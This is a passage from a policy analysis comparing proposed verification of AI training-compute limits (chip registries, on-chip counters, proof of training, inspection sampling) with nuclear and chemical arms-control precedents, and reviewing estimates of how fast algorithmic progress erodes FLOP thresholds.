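| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| On-chip operation counters | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Which training process produced a model | Needs research |

A chip registry is the closest of these to nuclear accounting. Chips can be counted individually, so, as with sealed fuel assemblies, none should be missing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes counting advanced chips at the factory, tracking them through packaging and sale, and recording each one's owner in a directory. The last holder would be held responsible for any chips that went missing along the way. At the time, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could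 make such chips, so few sites would have needed monitoring.

The registry would miss chips that smugglers divert and chips sold before it began. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If one buyer ran them all in a single cluster at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP/s each, the cluster would reach the EU threshold in about 54 days.

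Location checks could help find diverted chips. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is no more than 150 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

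Cloud companies already keep usage records to bill customers. These records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split a job among several providers. Classifiers add some information about what the chips are doing. In one test they identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs.

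Electricity use is hard to hide at large scale, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. This is the nearest equivalent to the cloth nuclear inspectors use to collect particles. A uranium particle can show that someone enriched uranium and to what level, but heat shows only that a building uses a lot of power. The power use of a climate simulation can look much like that of a training run, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often the two would be confused in power monitoring.

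A counter built into each chip would deal with the utilisation problem directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counter to find faults, and the chip's owner can access it through the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything passing in and out of the AI chip. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, by one estimate the paper cites, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread.

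According to the paper, a government with a good semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat these devices by opening a chip and altering it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive and would leave marks for inspectors to find. An IAEA seal works on the same principle, since anyone can cut it but inspectors will notice. A greater concern in the paper is that a state could build a hidden flaw into the design or the production line, because every chip would then carry it.

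### Recomputing parts of a training run

Counting operations still would not show which model they produced. To identify the model, Shavit proposes having chips save traces of it while it trains. At random moments, on average once every ten days in the paper's example, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. It then computes a short code from the copy, called a hash. Anyone with the copy can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the copy from the hash alone.

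The developer keeps the copies and a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the settings, and full sets of weights saved at intervals. Later, inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights.

Repeating all the training would take as much compute as the original run, so inspectors would choose a few pairs of consecutive saved weights, start from the earlier set in each pair and repeat only the steps in between. The result should be close to the later set but not identical, because hardware introduces small random differences. Inspectors would run these checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer would not have to hand over its data or its model.

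This works by sampling because inspectors need to find only one chip that took part. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s and secretly spreads a run of just under 10^25 operations over a year. That would occupy about 314 chips, or 0.314 percent of the total. A chip in use has about a 95 percent chance of saving at least one snapshot in a month. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, the number of chips to inspect each year is

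ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.95 × 0.00314) ≈ 771

Inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year, nearly a quarter of what the company owns, to catch a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The method therefore suits high thresholds much better than low ones.

Shavit also estimates the effort needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. Looking for runs of about 10^25 operations would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors; the IAEA had about 280 in 2021. Four times as many chips would require about four times as many inspectors. The method also gives its full assurance only for runs at least twice the chosen size, because snapshots from before a run reaches that size don't prove that it did. Having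 the same confidence about a run of exactly 10^25 operations would require roughly twice as many inspectors.

In this example, inspectors would catch the run within 30 days after it ended. The delay matters more for AI than for spent reactor fuel because a trained model works as soon as training finishes, while a state would still have to turn the fuel into weapon components. Inspectors could look for smaller runs to catch a large one halfway through, but this would again take more inspections.

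The scheme also has technical gaps. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware cannot yet reliably recognise AI training. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those the owner agreed to have monitored. A dishonest owner could train AI on the others, much as states that wanted a bomb built secret plants.

A developer might also invent a transcript. Researchers have already found ways to fool earlier methods of proving how someone trained a model, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. It is also not obvious how to stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. But companies often have good reasons to continue training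 an existing model, so the rule would need exceptions and a way to add up the computing across runs.

### Whether nuclear experience makes this manageable

Baker asks whether these problems are worse than those that nuclear negotiators solved. The comparison covers only AI treaties that set rules for training on large numbers of specialised chips and rely on mechanisms in the chips to verify compliance. Baker counts a problem as manageable if states adopted a nuclear inspection system that worked despite an equal or greater difficulty, and concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would meet this test.

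There are strong precedents for verification despite secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapons bases, which are at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid the warheads' design. States have also let the IAEA put cameras near secret centrifuges. They would probably not accept an inspector who could read a company's model, so Baker's argument depends on methods that check chips without exposing what is on them.

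Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, although the chips would cost more to make and might run more slowly. The remaining obstacle is a lack of legal authority and precedent. The IAEA overcame this in stages. It first inspected only a few reactors, then every declared facility, and it gained real powers to look for undeclared ones only after it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. In its early years, most states would have regarded a short-notice inspection as an intolerable breach of sovereignty.

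Baker therefore recommends that engineers develop secure, private and affordable ways to verify what chips have done, and that governments set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen later. Baker calls these "tall orders". Baker's argument relies on Shavit for its technical method, and Shavit cites Baker on monitoring chip production, so the two works do not independently support each other.

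The main weakness is that most of the problem lies in the first preparation. The nuclear cases are good evidence that states will accept intrusive inspections once a workable method exists, but they are no evidence that engineers will find one for AI. Nuclear inspectors could rely on scales and radiation detectors, whereas three years after Baker wrote, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated on-chip counters and proof of training as needing research. It also warned that these methods might arrive too late, because governments can require new chip features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

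A treaty about what AI systems may do would also be hard to audit. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but it does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A limit on training compute largely avoids this problem.

Baker also concedes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how somebody used software.

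Training could also become harder to detect. Baker and Shavit assume that it needs many specialised chips working closely together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so its network traffic looked little like that of a normal training cluster. It is unclear whether such methods can work for the largest models. If they can, an inspector would have to watch many small sites instead of a few very large ones.

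The nuclear record also offers limited reassurance. Baker reports no known major failure by the strongest verification system in each of three groups of treaties: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. But these systems have faced few serious attempts to cheat, and Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Investigations can also be slow. In 2021 the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol. Governments have tolerated that uncertainty partly because a bomb programme usually takes years, whereas the cluster of 50,000 chips needed only 90 days.

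Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system is easier to defend, because governments could start now with billing records and inspections and add a registry soon after. The Iraqi case suggests that the system should include, from the outset, the authority to inspect undeclared sites. The IAEA's negotiators mostly left that authority out, partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants.

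## Checking whether the thing is held or used up

The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium applies to a stock, an amount that someone holds at a given moment. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the total of a flow, an amount that someone produces or uses over a period, in this case computing operations. Inspectors who find a secret store of plutonium ten years late can still weigh it and take it away. If they find a secret data centre that late, the chips may still be there, but the operations are over.

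Plutonium-239, the isotope most useful for bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kg of it would lose only about 23 grams in a century. A state that separated and hid 1 kg a year would have a significant quantity after eight years, because the plutonium it had stored would still be usable in a bomb.

Operations can't be saved up the way a physical material can. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, can perform about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. If it sits idle for that hour, its owner loses the chance to perform them. Running the chip for an extra hour later doesn't make up the loss, because that hour was available anyway.

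The results of training accumulate. Developers save a model's weights at intervals and can resume from the last saved set after a pause of any length. They can therefore spread a training run over a long period, even though they cannot store computing operations.

### Trading time for chips

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips of this speed requires

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

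The developer can divide those chip-days between chips and days in many ways:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 2,900 | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 29,000 | 10 days | 100 days |

A limit on holdings works differently for chips and plutonium. Limiting someone to 7 kg of plutonium keeps them from ever having 8 kg, but a company limited to 2,900 chips can still reach 10^26 FLOP by running them for about 1,000 days. To cap the size of a run, a rule would have to limit its duration as well as the number of chips, or count the operations directly.

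The same problem affects thresholds based on a cluster's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives example thresholds of 10^20 FLOP/s for cluster capacity and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster just under the capacity threshold, working at 40 percent of its rated speed, would pass the training threshold in about three days. A speed threshold can identify who could carry out a large run soon, but a cluster that stays below it can still perform a large amount of computation over time.

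In practice, developers have a reason to limit the length of a training run. Chips and training methods improve, so a competitor who starts later may finish with a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has tried to calculate when a run becomes too long to be worthwhile. It assumes that a developer wants the best possible result by a given date and can't change its hardware or methods once the run starts. Starting later leaves less time to train but makes each unit of time more productive. If productivity grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best length for the run is 1/g years.

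The answer depends heavily on which improvements count. In Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, better hardware alone gives a limit of about 3.55 years. Adding the growth of developers' budgets cuts it to about nine months. The later analysis in Epoch AI's *Longest training run* combines hardware whose performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold a year with methods that become three times as efficient each year. This gives

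1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months,

with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasted 8.6 months would need about 11,000 chips. The 1,000-day run is almost four times as long as the model recommends.

A developer under a strict limit on chips could not buy better hardware by waiting, but it could benefit from better methods. If efficiency triples each year, the same formula gives a best training length of about 11 months. With 2,900 chips and 1,000 days available, the developer would do best to wait about 670 days and train for the remaining 330. It would use only a third of the operations the chips could perform in 1,000 days, yet its model would match one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods available on the first day. Extra time therefore makes up for a shortage of chips less well when the aim is the most capable model than when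 a rule counts operations.

This is an economic limit, and a patient developer can ignore it. A state that wants one particular capability and cannot buy more chips may accept a three-year run. It may also adopt better methods partway through, which the model does not account for. A limit on holdings is more effective against runs that are far too large for the permitted chips. Belfield suggests that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030. Such a run would take nearly 550 years on 29,000 of the chips in the table.

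### Chemical thresholds based on yearly amounts

The contrast with compute is weaker for chemicals, because much of chemical weapons law is already based on flows. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and Schedules 2 and 3 contain those with more industrial uses.

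Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. Each limit covers cases the other misses. A state that acquired half a tonne every month and used it at once would never hold more than half a tonne, but it would break the yearly limit. A state that acquired 0.8 tonnes a year and kept it all would break the limit on holdings in the second year. The equivalent for AI would be to limit both the chips a developer holds and the operations it uses.

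The rules for Schedules 2 and 3 depend on yearly activity at a plant. The treaty's inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), publishes these thresholds:

| Chemicals | What counts | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | Amount produced, processed or consumed in a year | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Same | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
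| Schedule 2B | Same | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Amount produced in a year | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under these rules a company can have duties without holding any of the chemical. Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2B chemical, is used to make mustard gas and some inks and dyes. A factory that buys 2 tonnes of it in a year, uses it all to make dye and ends the year with none must still declare the site. A warehouse that only stores the chemical does not cross this threshold. At sites already subject to inspection, inspectors consider the amount usually in storage, among other factors, when deciding how often to return.

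The chemical thresholds are also a precedent for a two-stage trigger. The declaration levels for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the inspection levels, according to UK government guidance (2025). A regulator could likewise ask developers to report training runs above one amount of compute and inspect only those above a larger one. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) applies to sites that expect to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year, which resembles a duty to notify a regulator before a large training run begins.

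Chemical and compute thresholds cover different periods, which makes the compute threshold harder to evade by going slowly. The chemical count starts again each calendar year, so a plant that made 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical every year for a decade would produce 250 tonnes without ever reaching the declaration threshold. The EU's compute threshold applies to the cumulative total for a model, however long the training takes. A developer that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a model in one year and the same amount in the next would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

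The convention also limits production equipment. A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes must make most of them at one small facility. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. The volume limits slow production much as a limit on chips slows training. The ban on continuous operation is there because small equipment can still produce a large amount if it never stops. A limit on chips has no equivalent to this ban unless it also restricts how long the chips may be used on one model.

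Compute thresholds therefore have a precedent in chemical thresholds, which also count activity. The objection that compute thresholds count activity works much better against comparisons with the IAEA's 8 kg. The chemical precedent is still limited, because inspectors can test the substance flowing through a plant and compare deliveries with products and waste, while an auditor of computing has to rely on the less direct methods in the previous section.

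### Enrichment as work performed

Nuclear engineers also have a unit for work performed, which is closer to a FLOP than a unit of mass is. Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. One SWU is one kilogram of separative work, but despite the name it does not measure a mass of uranium or an amount of energy.

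An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called the tails. The separative work is

P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is a function that gives a value to each level of enrichment:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

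Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to 90 percent and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails. To produce material containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity, it needs about 6.1 tonnes of feed and 5,400 separative work units (SWU). With centrifuges that each perform 5 SWU a year, 1,100 machines would take about a year and 110 would take about ten. As with chips, fewer centrifuges can do the same work given more time, and work lost while a machine stands idle cannot be recovered.

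The uranium stays enriched, however, so the work is preserved. Most of the work comes before 20 percent enrichment, so a state in the example that stopped at that level would already have done about 4,800 of the 5,400 SWU. It could store the uranium for decades and finish enriching it at any time.

A partly trained model stores earlier work in a similar way, since its developer can resume training from the saved weights. Inspectors can estimate how much separative work went into uranium from its mass and enrichment, but they cannot determine from a file of weights how many operations produced it. Nuclear rules can therefore control enrichment through the uranium and the machines without counting the work itself, while a training threshold in FLOP requires that count.

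### Whether anyone can stockpile chips

Operations do not last, so the closest thing to a stockpile in AI is a collection of chips. Belfield's argument that buyers would have to keep complying depends on the claim that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they fall behind within years or even months. A plutonium supplier has much less power over past buyers, who can keep the material for generations.

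The claim is mostly about competition. At Epoch's rate of improvement, the same money buys about 2.5 times as much computing after three years and 4.5 times as much after five. An owner of old chips falls behind anyone who can buy new ones, but the old chips continue to work. About 93,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, introduced in 2020, could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. The same run would take 29,000 of the faster chips in the table, which would need less space and electricity.

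Owners of stored chips can also benefit from better training methods, because the new software usually runs on the chips they already have. A stockpile may therefore become less useful for leading the field and more useful for reaching a fixed level of capability. This weakens Belfield's argument if a chip agreement is meant to keep everyone below some dangerous level, and supports it if the agreement is meant to keep a rival from catching up.

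Smuggling also suggests that chips stay valuable for more than a few months. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and in the American case described earlier, buyers were still willing to take legal risks for it more than two years later. But one case can't show how long chips keep their value in general, and these buyers may have had few alternatives.

A buyer who put the estimated 5,300 chips from that case in one cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months. Within Epoch's limit of 8.6 months, the cluster would reach about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold but far below the runs Belfield expects by 2030.

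How much chip smuggling matters depends on what the controls are for. Belfield assessed it in 2024 as relatively small and insignificant. A few thousand chips are a small loss under an export regime meant to keep a lead over a large rival, but they could matter a great deal under a treaty meant to stop anyone from exceeding a fixed number of operations. Their new owner can make up for having few chips by running them longer. Seizures and prosecutions also give only a lower bound on smuggling, since they leave out undetected cases.

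Belfield would respond with better records of both the stock and the flow. His version of the chip registry would track each advanced chip until it is destroyed. He suggests it could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Recording destruction is important because old chips remain useful. If owners could simply report a chip as worn out, it could leave the registry and keep working elsewhere.

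### Renting chips by the hour

A developer can use a great deal of computing without owning any chips, because cloud companies sell time on theirs. The customer buys a flow while the cloud company keeps the stock. The run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Renting that time at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million, whereas buying 29,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $870 million, not counting the building and the electricity supply.

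Renting therefore weakens any rule that depends on who holds the chips. A limit on each company's holdings would restrict the cloud company but not its customer. The customer could also be in a country that is not allowed to import the chips. A threshold in FLOP avoids this problem because it applies to the developer, regardless of who owns the hardware. For this reason, Belfield wants governments to collect information about large cloud jobs as well as large data centres.

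In another way, renting makes control easier, because the cloud company can stop a job by disconnecting the customer, who is then left without the chips. A government that sold the same chips abroad would have to persuade the buyer to return them. Nuclear suppliers get some of the same advantage when they lease reactor fuel and take it back after use.

Enrichment is already a service of this kind. A power company can supply natural uranium to an enrichment plant and pay for the separative work units (SWU) needed to enrich it for fuel. The company receives enriched uranium, which inspectors can track. A cloud customer instead receives a file of weights after a training run, and keeps it even if the provider then disconnects them.

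### The objection that chips have too many uses

One objection to the strictest proposals to control chips is that they could intrude on ordinary users. In large quantities, uranium is mainly useful for generating electricity and making bombs, so officials can control it at the power station, whatever people use the electricity for. Chips are themselves a general-purpose product, so a government that wants to prevent dangerous uses may have to examine what their users are doing.

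Critics add that no existing technical method can identify dangerous uses while keeping the others private. They also worry that whoever decides who may use large amounts of computing gains power over much of the economy, and that a government could use that power against political opponents. Some of these critics still accept limited export controls and rules that require sellers to check who their customers are, but their objection becomes stronger as the controls become more extensive.

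Belfield gives the usual reply that controls need to cover only a tiny share of chips. His rounded figure is based on an estimate of 0.00026 percent of all chips, or about 1 in 385,000. Even among high-end chips, the share is less than 1 percent. The rules would exclude phones, laptops, cars, household appliances and most business computers.

The figure is reassuring about the number of devices affected, but much less informative about the number of people. A small controller in a washing machine and a powerful data-centre processor each count as one chip. If the other 384,999 chips averaged 10^9 operations per second and the AI chip performed 10^15, the AI chip would provide about 72 percent of the computing capacity. The average is an assumption, but the example shows how a tiny fraction of chips can account for much of the computing capacity. Many people also share each data-centre chip,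 often through services they use every day.

How much a control intrudes on those people depends on what it requires. A registry of owners need not record what any customer is computing. A rule that developers must report runs above 10^26 FLOP affects only a few companies. Monitoring every job on a cloud company's chips would affect all of its customers, most of whom will never come near the threshold.

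Chemical inspectors already deal with products that have many ordinary uses, and the convention limits how far they can intrude. The OPCW's rules for Schedule 3 plants allow at most two routine inspections of a site per year, each lasting no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors may look at records only if the state agrees that this would help. Each country's combined yearly inspections at Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants covered by the convention also cannot exceed three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight.

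These limits suggest that a general-purpose industry can operate under quantity thresholds. But chemical inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they are chiefly looking for chemicals that should not be there and can often test for them without learning who the plant's customers are. An inspector trying to identify a secret training run may need information about the customer's work.

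Belfield's reply is most convincing for rules about the very largest clusters, and weaker if a government also wants to stop slow runs. With the chips in the table, preventing an owner from reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would require a limit of 29,000 chips, while preventing it within ten years would require a limit of about 790. The lower limit would cover many more companies and perhaps some universities, and it would still need separate rules for rented chips.

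## Estimating how fast a fixed amount of compute gains in capability

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a developer with 2,900 chips could gain by waiting to train a model. The same improvement weakens a legal threshold, because the amount of compute it leaves unregulated can produce more capable models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. How serious it is depends on how fast methods improve, and published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

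### The drift formula

Suppose training methods become g times as efficient each year. A capability that takes C operations today will then take, after t years,

C / g^t

operations. The requirement falls tenfold after

1 / log10(g) years.

If g is 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 2.1 years. A regulator might set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because of what a model trained with that much compute can do. After 2.1 years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

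The formula also implies that after the same 2.1 years, 10^25 FLOP achieves what used to take 10^26 FLOP. Researchers call the larger figure "effective compute", the actual number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

All this assumes that g is constant over time and the same for every developer and every size of training run. None of these assumptions is quite true, which explains some of the disagreement over the value of g.

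### Three published estimates

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in compute efficiency each year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

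Few tests stay useful for that long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

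capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To convert that rise into compute saved, Ho and colleagues needed a value for k, and they took it from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, which gives

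g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

That estimate rests on only twelve models, four in each family. The Llama 2 family alone implies a gain of about 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20×. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×. A separate calculation that tracks the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, gives about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

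The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and takes their scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows a 16-fold gain a year. A weighted average of the lines gives 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60.

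| Estimate | Gain a year (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years for what now takes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, because one A100 chip at its rated speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days.

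The weighted average also depends heavily on one row of the results table in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That row, for a score of 45, shows a gain of nearly 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without it, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25, while the median stays at about 16. Only three rows cover more than two years, and they show yearly gains of about 16-, 11- and 9-fold. Those three are better guides to what happens to a threshold over several years, although they concern fairly low scores.

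The post does not rely on the figure of 60 either. It estimates a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. One critic of the method still forecast that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall thirteenfold in the year from September 2025, which the post considers quite likely.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of both papers by Ho and colleagues, estimates about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but argues that several imperfect methods are unlikely to all point to rapid progress by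 coincidence.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure partly different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from text. MIRI's figure also includes gains from the refinement that follows, and it measures catch-up, the speed at which later developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Those developers know that the goal is possible and can train on an existing model's outputs. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because doing so requires knowing how well the old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them.

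Catch-up is the relevant rate for a threshold meant to keep a capability rare, but benchmark scores probably exaggerate it. In the discussion under MIRI's post, critics pointed out that newer developers tune their models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. Newer models may also use more compute to answer each question, which isn't counted in training compute.

The estimated rate also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to add little, but they might have needed an absurd amount to reach a hard one, which makes better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. There may therefore be no single value of g. A regulator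 worried about one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, would need the rate for that ability, but these estimates are for general performance.

The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI reports an argument by researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. Epoch AI also lists a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 estimate, based on updated data.

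Better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. If methods had become 10 times as efficient each year, they would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Epoch AI doubts that changes in the models' design could explain so much. Developers now filter their data carefully and generate some of it with other models, which can greatly reduce the compute a new model needs. A comparison at a fixed amount of compute suggests slower progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out in 2020, but does much better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison a gain of about 2- to 5-fold a year.

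### Gains that depend on scale

Large training runs may benefit more from new methods than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), after earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and compared the compute needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute by less than tenfold. Even with estimates for untested improvements added, the total for small models was below 100-fold. Over eleven years, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take at least five and a half years.

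They also compared two designs for language models, the LSTM and the transformer, at different scales. The LSTM was a leading design until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, which most current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

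Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to about 10^23 FLOP, which is typical of recent notable models but far below the largest runs. At that scale, they could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold since the LSTM. Most of it came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Much of the seemingly steady progress may therefore come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale.

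The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions rely on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute tested. Ho and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to check.

If gains do depend on scale, the drift formula is unreliable over long periods. Each time the compute needed for a capability falls, the next improvement applies to a smaller run, where it may save less. The requirement could drop quickly from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and then more slowly. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing might also slow the drift, because developers could no longer get the extra gains from scale. This would help a strict cap more than a reporting rule, which lets runs keep growing. Better data could still reduce the requirement in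 either case.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the EU threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published the figures needed to estimate its training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them to process any one token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

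This is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took more than eleven times as much compute and was well above the threshold.

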